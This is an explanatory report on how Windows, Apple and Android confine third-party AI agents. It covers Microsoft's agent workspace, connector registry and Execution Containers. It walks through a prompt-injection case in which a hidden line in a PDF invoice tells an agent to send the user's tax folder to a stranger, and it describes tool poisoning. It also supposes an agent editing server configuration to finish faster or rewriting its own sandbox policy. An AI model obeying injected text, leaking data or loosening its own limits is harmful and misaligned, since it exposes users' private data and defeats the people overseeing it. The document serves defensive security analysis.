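# Sandboxing and Developer Rules for Third-Party AI Agents on Windows, Apple and Android Devices

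## What a sandbox is, and why AI agents are hard to sandbox

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening files, running code or operating apps, to complete a user's task. Many of the agents people install on computers and phones are third-party, meaning they come from a company other than the platform owner. The platform owner is the company that controls the operating system and, usually, its app store: Microsoft for Windows, Apple for the iPhone and the Mac, and Google for Android.

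Platform owners limited what other companies' programs could do long before agents existed. Their main tool is the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, devices, network addresses and other programs a program can reach. The system must enforce these limits from outside the program. An agent whose written instructions tell it to leave a folder alone is not in a sandbox if it can still open the folder.

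Engineers built sandboxes to protect against malicious programs and legitimate programs that an attacker can take over through a flaw. An agent can do the same damage without malicious code or a flaw.

### How an operating system confines a program

The oldest method is the user account. Every running program belongs to an account, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each request to open a file against that account's rights. Accounts keep one person's files from another person and keep ordinary users from altering the system. They don't separate programs that the same person runs, so a game can normally read the same tax returns as that person's tax program.

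A per-app sandbox separates programs from one another instead. Android does this with the older mechanism for separating users. It gives each app its own user ID and process, so the kernel treats two apps much as it would treat two people. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, an app cannot by default read another app's data or dial the phone, and breaking out of a properly configured sandbox generally means compromising the kernel. The kernel enforces the sandbox, so it applies whatever language the developer used. Apps still share the network, and they can share files through approved methods. For example, an app that wants a PDF from shared storage has to open a system screen where the user picks the document. The iPhone works similarly. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each third-party app has its own home directory and can reach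 other information only through services that the system provides.

Permission prompts control access by kind of data. The system pauses a program's request and asks the user whether to allow it. On the Mac, a subsystem called Transparency, Consent and Control does this for the camera and microphone, location, photos, contacts, calendars, the main user folders and the data of other apps, according to *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024). These permissions are coarse, so a user who lets a program into the Documents folder gives it access to everything there, for any purpose the program may later have.

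Prompts also depend on the user understanding the question. When Microsoft introduced an optional sandbox for desktop programs in *Public Preview* (2023), it warned that people can understand a request to open their documents but not a request to open a system setting, and that a compromised program could exploit that confusion to escape its sandbox. One remedy in that design is to treat the user's choice of a file in the ordinary "open" window as consent for that file alone.

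The last method is the virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Windows includes a disposable one called Windows Sandbox. According to Microsoft's *Win32 app isolation*, a program installed there cannot affect the host computer, and closing the window deletes the program and its files. A virtual machine shares only what someone connects to it, typically a network link and perhaps a folder. This is the strongest separation of the four methods but the least convenient for an agent, because an empty machine has no invoices, mail or browser signed in to a bank.

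### Desktops start open and phones start closed

On a desktop computer, a program traditionally inherits all of its user's access. Microsoft has said that a Windows program running with the user's privilege can give itself access to the user's information without consent. On an undated support page, Microsoft tells users that, for much of their personal data, the only sure way to keep a desktop app from reading it unnoticed is not to install or use the app. In *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox* (2026), software engineer Peter Merikan suggests testing a coding agent by asking it to list every credential it can find on the machine, without printing the values. He reports that the agent usually lists the common places where secrets are stored, but in practice can access almost everything else on the computer too.

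Phones start from the other end. An app begins with its own data and little more, and everything further needs a grant.

The two are converging slowly. In February 2026, Microsoft announced phone-style prompts for access to files, the camera and the microphone on Windows, to be phased in on unspecified dates (*Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent*). By 30 October, a beta version of Windows 11 let users allow or deny individual desktop apps access to the camera, microphone and location (Huculak, 2026, *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade*). These controls did not cover files, and programs that already had access kept it. The Mac falls between the two. Every Mac program, sandboxed or not, needs the user's consent before it reads Documents, Desktop, Downloads or iCloud Drive (Apple, *Controlling app access to files in macOS*).

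Copying the phone model to desktops is not enough, because that model suits programs with modest and predictable needs. It rests on least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its current task requires. A developer can work out what access an ordinary program needs. Microsoft supplies a tool that runs a desktop program in a learning mode and logs each permission it would need inside a sandbox. The developer then copies the list into the program's package.

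The developer of a general-purpose agent can't list in advance the access it will need, because that depends on what the user asks it to do long after installation. The same agent may pay a bill one day and sort photographs the next. The developer can request broad access at the start, which gives up least privilege, or have the agent ask at every step, which makes it tiresome to use and teaches people to click "allow" automatically.

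Agents also operate other programs, while a sandbox is largely meant to keep programs apart. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* lists actions that a sandboxed Mac app may not take, including sending commands to arbitrary apps, using the accessibility interface (through which one program can read and press another's buttons) in assistive apps, and simulating the user's input in "open" and "save" windows. These powers would be useful to a malicious program, but also to an agent that someone has asked to fill in a form in another application.

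### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a PDF invoice. The PDF also contains an instruction, in text too faint for a person to notice, to send the user's tax folder to a stranger's address. If the agent sends the folder, it has followed a prompt injection. A prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads, such as a web page or file, that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

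The weakness comes from how language models read text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers learned to stop SQL injection completely by passing the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives the user's request and the contents of the PDF as one run of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. OpenAI has similarly said that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

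Developers can reduce the risk by training models to rank the user's instructions above anything in a document, marking outside text as such, and running filters that look for attacks. These measures help, but unevenly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.6 model failed on about 0.05% of one set of attacks typed straight into the chat, while attacks that came through tools and outside content, as the invoice does, succeeded more often. Attackers can also keep rewording a request to get past a filter. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means talking a person into something. For example, a polite note saying that the accountant needs the tax folder before the payment can clear contains no suspicious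 string for a filter to catch.

Better training therefore makes successful attacks rarer, but the damage one can do depends on the agent's access. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives a much older example of this problem, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates code) kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write in that directory. Users could also name a file where the compiler should put debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it wrote its notes over the billing records.

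The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the operators who had licensed it, and it could not show which authority it was using for a given write. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate access and someone tricks it into using that access on their behalf. Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could not refuse all writes to its own directory, because some users might have good reason to request them, and a list of forbidden file names would need a new entry for each new sensitive file.

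Hardy's solution was to have the user give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability is a token that both identifies one file and grants the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over. The "open" window on a modern system works similarly, because choosing a file also grants access to it.

Agents closely fit the description of a confused deputy, but the remedy, capabilities, only partly carries over to them. The compiler's code had a separate step for each kind of output, so a programmer could tie each step to the right authority. In an agent, one model decides every action from a context that mixes the user's words with the stranger's. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to focus on fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do. Capabilities can still serve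 as such a limit. An agent that holds a token only for the invoice cannot send the tax folder, however thoroughly the PDF misleads it. But capabilities do not protect the tax folder if the user has given the agent access to it for a legitimate reason.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three properties that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three is open to exfiltration, the sending of data out of a device to someone who should not have it. Users can check for themselves whether an agent has these properties.

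The invoice agent has all three, and every component in the chain can work as its makers intended. The PDF software extracts the text correctly. The file system opens the tax folder because the user's account permits it or the user earlier clicked "allow". The mail program sends a well-formed message. A sandbox blocks actions that exceed a program's permissions, but this agent stays within its permissions, so the platform owner has no flaw to patch.

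Removing any one of the three properties stops the attack, but each is hard to give up. The agent can't avoid untrusted content, because the user wants it to read the invoice. Willison observes that companies fixing their products have usually closed the outward channel. But even loading an image can send data out, because a program can put stolen text in the image's web address. A desktop agent can seldom work without any network access, because in many products the model runs on the developer's servers. Of the three properties, a file sandbox can most cleanly remove access to private data, provided the task does not need it.

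The three can also come together without any developer planning it. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, to find and call tools offered by other programs. A user may add a mail tool from one company and a file tool from another. Each may be harmless alone, and a platform owner that reviews them one by one will not see the combination.

Meta has turned the idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Under the rule, until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: exposure to untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. Including "change state" makes the rule broader than Willison's version, because it covers harms that don't involve leaking data, such as a payment to a fraudster.

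David C cites a stricter principle, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has read the invoice PDF could then not open the tax folder, because the sender has no right to open it. But the sender has no right to make payments from the user's account either, so the agent could not do what the user asked. The agent can do the task without access to the tax folder, but it needs the ability to pay, so some check outside the model has to protect payments instead of isolation.

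### Four ways a rule can bind a developer

Even an excellent sandbox from a platform owner may protect nobody if developers are free to ignore it. How strongly a rule binds developers depends on what happens to those who don't follow it.

The firmest rules are the ones the system enforces on every program. An iPhone app cannot opt out of its sandbox, and a Mac program sold outside Apple's store still cannot skip the consent prompt for the Documents folder. The Android 9 compatibility rules in *UID and Process Isolation* also require hardware makers to support the per-app sandbox on every device.

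Other rules are conditions of a store listing. Apple has required programs in the Mac App Store to use the App Sandbox since 2012, but the sandbox was still optional for programs distributed elsewhere when *State of the Sandbox* (2019) examined it. A developer who doesn't want to use it can offer the program on a website instead, but loses the store's customers. Listing conditions can also cover conduct that no operating system can observe, such as what a company does with a user's files after they reach its servers. Stores rely on review, complaints and the threat of removal to enforce those conditions.

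A rule may instead apply only to apps that use a particular interface. Apple, for example, controls third-party access to user information and to features such as iCloud through entitlements, which are declarations signed into an app so that nobody can change them afterwards. Rules of this kind matter especially for agents, because the interfaces they most need are the ones for operating other apps.

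These three kinds of rule are mandatory, since a developer who declines them loses access to what they protect. The remaining kind is a voluntary tool, a sandbox or interface that the platform owner offers and the developer may leave unused. On Windows, for example, most desktop programs in Microsoft's modern package format run by default at what Microsoft calls "full trust", with the same permissions as any standard desktop app, and a developer who wants the stricter AppContainer sandbox has to declare it. Microsoft said in 2023 that its sandbox for traditional desktop programs was designed to become the default on Windows. Privacy Guides' *Windows is Testing New Privacy Protections For Apps* (2026) found it still in preview, with its latest updates dating from 2024.

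### Three questions about the invoice

The invoice task lets us compare platforms whose rules use different terms. An agent has to pay a PDF invoice that hides an instruction to send the user's tax folder to a stranger. In the worst case, the model follows the hidden instruction. The questions are then whether the agent can read the tax folder, whether it can send the folder out, and whether it can pay without the user's confirmation. The table gives the answers for each method of confinement on its own, before any platform adds further rules.

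| Confinement | Read the tax folder? | Send it out? | Pay without confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account only | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can use a signed-in payment session |
| Permission prompts for folders | Only if the user has allowed the folder that holds it | Yes, once it has read it | Yes, if it can use a signed-in payment session |
| Per-app sandbox | Only if the user has given the app that folder | Yes, once it has read it, if the app has network access | Through its own link to a payment service, but not by operating the bank's app without a special permission |
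| Virtual machine holding only the invoice | No | It has only the invoice to send | Only if the user has signed in to a payment service inside it |

The second question concerns the stranger, not the agent's developer. An agent whose model runs in the cloud sends what it reads to its developer in normal use, and the user may have agreed to that. The platform's data-handling rules govern what the developer may keep or pass on, and no sandbox on the device can enforce those rules.

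Confinement helps least with payments. The operating system cannot distinguish a transfer to a plumber from a transfer to a thief, because both are encrypted connections to the same bank. The only way to tell them apart is to show the user the payee and amount and ask for confirmation. That step must run in code the model cannot operate, whether in the payment service, the operating system or an isolated part of the agent's software, because otherwise the agent could confirm the payment itself.

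## Windows: agent accounts, the agent workspace and rules for agent connectors

A desktop program on Windows normally runs in its user's account and can open whatever that user can open. In Microsoft's first design for AI agents, the agent gets its own account, as a second person sharing the computer would, and the user chooses which files to share with it.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (16 October 2025) gives four principles for this design. Agents have accounts separate from the user's. They start with limited permissions and gain only the access that the user explicitly grants and can later revoke. Agents that integrate with Windows must be signed by a trusted source, so that certificate checks and antivirus software can block malicious ones. The privacy principle is less strict. Windows will "support" agents in collecting and processing data only for clearly defined purposes,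 but Microsoft describes no test of whether developers keep to them.

### What Microsoft released, previewed and stopped promoting

Microsoft's own Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through a user's apps, was the first agent to use the design. It ran in an agent workspace, a separate desktop set aside for the agent, and began reaching Windows Insiders (people who test unreleased versions of Windows) on 17 November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025). A day later, Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a private preview of the workspace and a public preview of an on-device registry for agent connectors, which are MCP servers that app developers register with Windows so that agents can use their apps' functions. Testers received the registry on 5 December, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7344* (2025).

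The rollout then seems to have stalled. In *Why On Demand Agentic Registry is unable for non Copilot+ PCs?*, a March 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum, Arrieta Dominguez (2026) asked why a PC lacked the registry's program, and a Microsoft moderator replied that the program came only with Insider builds. In April, Microsoft listed its administrator policies for workspaces and connectors as applying only to Insider builds. In May, it still labelled the registry as prerelease software that might change substantially.

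Microsoft did release Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit for running an agent or its code under a declared policy. It became generally available in October 2026, according to *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, a Microsoft announcement reposted on Windows 11 Forum. One MXC mode keeps the idea of a separate account, but Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) said in June that the mode's first release would support only non-interactive sessions, whereas the workspace gave the agent a desktop to work on. The original plan also included using Entra, Microsoft's identity service for businesses, to distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. In October, this was still due "soon", according to *Microsoft Execution Containers*.

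Microsoft's marketing to developers has moved in the same direction. An older version of its page for agent developers, *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*, promoted connectors, the registry and the workspace. By November 2026 the page had become *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, which promotes MXC and mentions neither the registry nor the workspace.

Copilot Actions, at least in its original form, has probably been retired too. It was an experiment in Copilot Labs, and Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says that users lose access to Labs and its experiments as Microsoft updates their accounts, a process that began in August 2026. The FAQ does not name Copilot Actions.

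Microsoft does not appear to have announced an end to the workspace or the registry, but both are best described as previews that never reached general release and that Microsoft has stopped promoting. Their rules are still worth examining in detail because they show what Microsoft asks of outside developers when it controls where an agent runs.

### Inside the agent workspace

The "Experimental agentic features" switch in Windows Settings must be on before Windows can create accounts and workspaces for agents. The switch itself contains no AI and is off by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the workspace, explains that only an administrator can turn it on, and that it then applies to every user of the computer.

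Once the switch is on, Windows can give an agent a standard account, which has no administrator rights. Windows' ordinary file checks then block that account from most of the user's files. Origin's researchers reverse-engineered the registry software for *ODR* (2026) and found that the account Windows creates to run a connector is like any other user account. The protection comes from its being separate from the user's own account. Microsoft says it will add stricter rules for agent accounts in later releases.

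The agent also gets its own Windows session, with a desktop where it can open apps while the user keeps working. The session limits what the agent can see of the user's desktop. Windows treats the agent much like a second person signed in to the computer, so a user who shuts down while Copilot Actions is busy may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC," which is a known bug.

An agent can request access to six folders in the user profile, where people keep most of their files: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, once a user turned the feature on, Windows gave any agent that needed files read and write access to all six. Users could refuse only by turning the whole feature off. This was hard to reconcile with the principle that an agent gets only the access the user explicitly grants.

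Since the December build, Windows by default asks the user when an agent requests files in these folders. A settings page for each agent offers three choices: always allow, ask every time, or never allow. Permission given to one agent does not carry over to another.

The choice still covers all six folders together, so the prompt doesn't let a user share Downloads but not Documents, or share just one PDF. Origin found the same limit in the database where Windows stores these decisions, which could record only "Files" as the resource and "KnownFolders" as the operation. The support page says an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but a standing grant of six folders meets none of these criteria. Users can give narrower access by hand, because Microsoft says they can share files with an agent's account just as they would with a family member's.

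Only the operating system's own account can open the database of permission records, so an agent cannot secretly change its own permissions.

Windows also asks for consent when an agent first tries to use a connector, again with an "always allow" option. Microsoft commits much less firmly to approval of individual actions. On its support page, Microsoft sets a goal that users approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken" and says people should be able to review an agent's plan before it is carried out. For the preview, though, Microsoft promised only that Copilot Actions "may request" extra approval for sensitive steps. The agent makes that request, and Microsoft describes no mechanism by which Windows would stop an agent that didn't make it.

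Logging is the last part of the design. Because the agent acts under its own account, an administrator can tell its actions from the user's in the ordinary Windows logs. Origin counted about two dozen more events that the registry software records, including one for each tool call and one for each consent decision, which names the agent, the connector and the outcome. Microsoft's principles call for a log that would show if someone had tampered with it. In the invoice example, such records would help someone work out afterwards which program opened the tax folder, but they would not stop the folder from being sent off the computer.

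### What the workspace does not isolate

Microsoft compares the workspace with Windows Sandbox, the disposable virtual machine built into Windows. Microsoft says that a separate session is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations and still provides isolation, but it does not say that the isolation is equally strong. Unlike the virtual machine, a workspace shares the copy of Windows that the user is running and works on the user's real files, so if an agent overwrites a spreadsheet in Documents, the change persists.

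Microsoft says the workspace rests on recognized security boundaries that it will defend under its usual servicing criteria, which means it will treat a way through them as a flaw to fix. But these boundaries separate the agent from what the user has not shared, so an agent that emails a shared file to a stranger has not crossed them.

By default, the agent can use any app installed for all users of the computer, unless someone reinstalls the app for particular accounts. It can also open any folder that every signed-in account can open, such as the public profile. According to Microsoft's documentation on containing connectors, a program in an agent session can go online and run other programs there, but it cannot directly reach the user's settings, stored credentials or open windows. Of Willison's three dangerous properties, the workspace therefore restricts access to private data but not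 the ability to send data out.

Microsoft's support page has a warning about prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection. It says malicious text in a document or an app's interface could lead an agent to exfiltrate data or install malware. An agent that works by looking at the screen can therefore be attacked through a pop-up or a button label as well as through a PDF. Microsoft advises people to understand these risks before they enable an agent.

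The containment documentation says that running connectors separately limits "vulnerability to threats like cross-prompt injection attacks". A separate account limits the damage an attack can do but does not make the attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft said in June 2026 that its Defender antivirus offers all Windows customers real-time protection against prompt injection, but it gave no figures for how often this works.

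### How the connector registry works

Connectors let an agent use an app without having to click through its interface. Windows has built-in connectors, including one for File Explorer that finds and organizes files and one that changes system settings. Microsoft named two third-party agents, Manus and Anthropic's Claude, among those using the File Explorer connector.

Without the registry, an agent connects to an MCP server directly. The registry puts a Windows program, odr.exe, between them. According to Origin, when a developer registers a connector, Windows rewrites the command that starts it so that an agent using the listing launches odr.exe instead. That program runs in the user's account, starts the connector in a separate account and passes messages between the agent and the connector.

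It runs several checks before passing anything on. It identifies the calling program by its certificate and package details, and refuses a short list of callers, including the Command Prompt and PowerShell. It checks whether the administrator's policy allows the connector and whether the connector's manifest, the file that describes it, is valid. Finally, it checks whether the user has allowed this agent to use this connector, and asks the user if no answer is recorded. These checks run outside the model, so a prompt injection cannot make the model skip them.

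Windows has a weak point in how it grants agents access to files. The permission applies to the host app, the program the user deals with directly, rather than to each connector. Once a user lets an agent's file connector read the six folders, every other connector that the agent uses can read them too. Suppose the invoice agent also uses a currency converter from an unknown developer. The user allowed file access so that the agent could find the invoice, but the converter can now read the same folders and also has an internet connection. In May 2025, Microsoft said that users would control the privileges of each server, to limit the damage from an attack on any one of them, but the preview does not give users that control over file access.

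### What connector developers have to do

Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (May 2025) listed five requirements for inclusion in the registry. The November announcement added a sixth, containment by default. The table compares all six with Microsoft's later documentation.

| Duty | Position in Microsoft's later documentation | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the code | Kept: a package's identity must come from trusted signing | Registry connectors, and agents that integrate with Windows |
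| Have package identity | Kept: a contained connector needs a package in Microsoft's MSIX format | Registry connectors, and agents that call the registry |
| Declare the privileges needed | Kept in part: the containment rules describe declarations only for the user's folders | Registry connectors that want the user's files |
| Keep tool definitions fixed | Kept: the manifest must list the tools in advance | Registry connectors that run contained |
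| Have exposed interfaces security-tested | Absent from the November criteria and from the containment requirements | Nobody, on the documented criteria |
| Run contained by default | Kept: packaged connectors always run contained in the preview | Packaged connectors on the device, not remote ones |

None of the six rules applies to every agent on Windows. The rules cover agents only when they use Microsoft's new features. For example, Microsoft lists package identity as a prerequisite for an app that calls connectors through the registry.

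The rule on fixed tools addresses an attack called tool poisoning, in which a connector's description of its own tools contains instructions meant for the model. A connector could pass inspection with harmless descriptions and change them later. Microsoft therefore wants the descriptions in the manifest, and Origin confirmed that the registry's software checks that the list is present and valid before it runs a connector. This check doesn't prevent a tool described as fetching the weather from doing something else when an agent calls it, or a description from being malicious from the first day. Security testing might have caught some of these cases, but the later lists of duties omit it.

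Declared privileges also cover less than the May wording suggests. A connector must declare access to the user's documents, and the user then sees a prompt. But it can use the internet and run programs in its own session without declaring anything.

Containment restricts how developers can package a connector. A contained connector has to be a Windows executable inside an MSIX package. MCP bundles, a common format for distributing these servers, cannot run contained, and Microsoft warns that servers registered that way are not reachable through the registry by default. A user can change that with the "Reduce protections for agent connectors" setting, which Microsoft offers for testing and labels as a risk. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) calls the equivalent policy "bypass". Origin found that it was off by default on its test machine and had no effect on connectors from MSIX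 packages.

Remote connectors are a larger exception. Microsoft's *MCP server overview* describes a command-line tool that developers can use to register a server that runs in the cloud. Windows can check and log an agent's calls to such a server, but it cannot confine the code that runs there. Administrators can block remote connectors, though Origin found that Windows allows them by default. The policies for blocking them, and for turning off workspaces or connectors altogether, cover the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows but not Pro.

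### Will developers "be required" to comply?

In November 2025, press articles such as Windows Central's *Microsoft just revealed how Windows 11 is evolving into an agentic OS* and Petri's *Windows 11 Takes Its First Step Toward True Agentic Computing* presented the workspace as a change to Windows as a whole. That description could easily lead to the claim that agent developers "will be required" to follow Microsoft's rules.

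In May 2025, Microsoft wrote that MCP servers "will be required" to meet the baseline "in order to appear in" the registry. Similarly, agents must meet the October principles to use the new agentic capabilities in Windows. Some later wording is looser. The October post says that agents "that integrate with Windows" must be signed, and the November post says only that agents must be signed. The November post also says that connectors and agents "running on Windows" must meet the platform's security bar. That sounds universal, but the penalty given in the next sentence is that the registry will not return the agent or connector in its results.

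A developer can accept that penalty. Origin states that MCP servers do not have to go through the registry, and an agent can start one directly, as agents did before the registry existed. In the terms used earlier, these are mandatory rules attached to an optional interface. A desktop agent on Windows already has access to the user's files and can control other programs, so the registry offers it convenience more than access.

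Microsoft assumes in its current guidance that many agents will run outside the separate account. In the developer page's example, a coding agent runs in the user's session, and its tool calls and code "can" run inside containers.

### The invoice on Windows

The invoice agent can run on Windows either in a workspace or as an ordinary desktop program whose developer has ignored everything described above. As before, the table assumes that the model follows the hidden instruction.

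| Agent | Read the tax folder? | Send it out? | Pay without confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent workspace | Yes, if the folder is inside one of the six and the user has allowed file access | Yes, once it has read it | Only through a payment service the user has signed in to inside the workspace, or through a connector |
| Ordinary desktop program | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can use a signed-in payment session |

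In the workspace, whether the agent can read a tax folder depends on where the folder is and how the user answers a permission prompt. The user has good reason to accept, because the agent needs permission to read the invoice in Downloads. Accepting also gives the agent access to Documents, where many people would keep a tax folder. The agent still cannot read a tax folder elsewhere in the user's profile, or one in Documents if the user refuses the prompt and instead shares a folder that holds only the invoice.

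Once the agent has the files, it can easily send them out by uploading the folder to a website. It cannot simply email them from the user's own mailbox, because its separate account keeps it away from the user's stored credentials.

The workspace protects the payment most. The user's browser, with its open bank session, runs under a different account and on a different desktop, so the agent cannot click anything in it. But to have the agent pay the bill, the user has to either sign in to the bank inside the workspace or allow a payment connector. After that, Windows does not ask the user to confirm the payee or the amount, so any confirmation has to come from the bank, the connector or the agent's developer.

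An agent that runs as an ordinary program faces none of these obstacles, and Windows records its actions as the user's own. It also works when the "Experimental agentic features" switch is off, so a cautious user who leaves the switch off blocks only the agents that run under Microsoft's restrictions.

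## Windows: Microsoft Execution Containers

An agent that runs as an ordinary desktop program falls outside Microsoft's rules for workspaces and connectors. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a sandbox toolkit for developers of such agents. A developer builds it into an agent and lists the files and network addresses that the agent, or some part of it, needs, and Windows blocks access to any others.

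Microsoft introduced MXC as an early preview at its Build conference on 2 June 2026. It released version 1.0 and declared MXC generally available on 7 October, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026). The code is open source and also runs on Linux and macOS. On Windows, Microsoft supports the default container only in Windows 11 version 24H2 and later.

MXC translates one policy format into the settings of several sandboxes, which enforce the restrictions. Some of these sandboxes have long been part of Windows.

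### One run, from policy to result

In its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent asked to update a website. The agent has to change the site's files and may also need to read the live server's configuration, but it should not be able to edit that configuration. Even without an attacker, an agent with the user's full access might edit the configuration to finish faster, and break the site.

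To prevent it, the developer writes a policy that allows read and write access to the site's folder but only read access to the server configuration. The agent's software then sends MXC a request with the policy, the command to run and the type of container. MXC checks the request and translates the policy into that container's settings. On Windows it uses a process container unless the developer chooses another type.

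Windows starts the command inside the container. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, examined the source code of the June preview and found that MXC created the process in a suspended state and let it run only after attaching the last of its restrictions, so the program never ran without them. Windows then refuses any access that the policy does not grant, regardless of the model's output. When the command finishes, MXC passes its output back to the agent's software. A developer can keep some containers open for several tasks to save the time needed to rebuild them.

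The agent cannot widen these limits during a run because the policy stays outside the container. However, if the developer keeps the policy file in a folder that the agent can write to, the agent could edit the policy for the next run.

The developer also decides whether to put only the model's generated code, the agent's plugins and tools, or the whole agent inside the container. Anything left outside keeps the user's normal access, so a strict policy on generated code doesn't limit which files the agent can open through a tool outside the container.

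### A short policy

The example below uses the version 1.0 format and adapts a sample from CodeReport Global. It runs a script that reads an invoice.

```
await run({
  command: 'node C:\\AgentWork\\read-invoice.js',
  filesystem: { readonlyPaths: ['C:\\AgentWork'] },
  network: { egress: { default: 'deny' } },
  timeoutMs: 60_000,
});
```

The first line inside the brackets gives the command. The file rule lets the command read, but not change, one folder that holds only the script and the invoice. "Egress" means outgoing traffic, and the network rule blocks all of it. The last line stops the command after 60 seconds.

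A process container starts with almost no access to the user's files, so the tax folder stays blocked even though the policy does not mention it. Developers can also list denied paths to exclude part of a large folder they have granted, such as the tax folder within Documents.

Other settings control whether the program can use the clipboard, show windows or send keystrokes to other programs. Holmwood found that in the preview code, these were off and network access was blocked unless the policy allowed them.

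This policy would suit an agent that only has to find the amount and the payee. To pay the bill, some part of the agent must connect to a payment service. The developer can either allow that connection in the policy or have a part of the agent outside the container make the payment.

Policies for real programs are harder to write, because these programs open many files that their developers never think about. MXC therefore has an audit mode, which records what a program uses and drafts a policy from the record. The sandbox is off during an audit, so Microsoft warns developers never to audit untrusted code. Audit mode also suits general-purpose agents poorly, because a recording of one task is a poor guide to what the next will need. The developer can write a separate policy for each kind of task, but it is easier to write one that is broad enough for all of them.

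### AppContainer

Process isolation relies mainly on AppContainer, the stricter sandbox that Windows already offered to packaged apps. A program the user starts normally has only the user's identity, so it can open whatever the user can.

AppContainer also gives the program its own identity. The program still runs in the user's session, but it can open one of the user's files only if the file's access list, which names who may open it, also allows the container. Windows grants broader permissions, such as outgoing internet access, through what it calls capabilities. Each covers a whole class of access, unlike the capabilities in Hardy's solution, which each cover one file.

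Holmwood describes further restrictions in the preview. MXC could stop the program from reading the clipboard, simulating the user's input or shutting down the computer. It could also block access to the part of the Windows kernel that handles graphics, where a flaw might let the program escape. MXC started the program without the agent software's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys.

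By default, a program in an AppContainer can also read files that Windows makes available to all packaged apps. A stricter mode removes most of that access.

MXC may apply the same file rules differently on different PCs, depending on their version of Windows. On recent versions, it passes the whole policy to Windows in a single call, and Windows builds the container. On other versions, MXC adds the container's identity to the access lists of the user's real files and removes it afterwards. A crash could leave those entries behind, so MXC keeps a record of each one and clears any leftovers the next time it starts.

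### Four kinds of isolation

A process container shares the Windows kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape the container. MXC also offers three heavier kinds of isolation. The table compares all four on Windows.

| Isolation | What it separates | Cost | Release status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | One program from the user's files, network and clipboard, within the user's own session | Lowest, with no second account or system to start | Generally available since October 2026 |
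| Session | The agent's account, desktop, clipboard and input from the user's | Windows has to create an account and share each folder with it | Experimental in June, unclear in October |
| Micro virtual machine | A small guest system from Windows itself | One version takes about 100 milliseconds to start and 100 MB of memory, and it runs a limited range of software | Experimental |
| Linux container | Linux programs from Windows, inside a virtual machine | Works only with Linux tools | Experimental in June, unclear in October |

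Session isolation builds on the idea of the agent workspace. In the preview, it required an Insider build of Windows. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026), an Italian guide from late October, still labels micro virtual machines "experimental" but lists session isolation and Linux containers without that label. CodeReport Global's description is ambiguous on this point.

In the preview of session isolation, sharing a folder with the agent's account also shared everything beneath it, so a careless request for the root of a drive would have opened almost the whole disk. Holmwood quotes a code comment that calls this "catastrophic" and describes an emergency filter, which silently dropped requests for drive roots, the Windows folder and a few others. Alternative spellings of a folder's path could get past the filter. According to the comment, the proper fix belongs in Windows.

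Micro virtual machines give stronger separation because the processor's virtualization features isolate the guest system from Windows. One of the two versions, NanVix, gives the guest copies of the permitted files instead of the originals, and copies the writable ones back after a normal exit. An agent could still ruin a spreadsheet that the policy let it edit, because the damaged copy would replace the original.

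Linux containers run through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), a Windows feature for running Linux programs. WSL containers became generally available in September 2026 (Pogorelec, *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*, 2026), but that release does not establish whether MXC's support for WSL is also generally available. MXC can also use Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, but the preview reused the same machine for successive runs, so one script's changes could affect the next.

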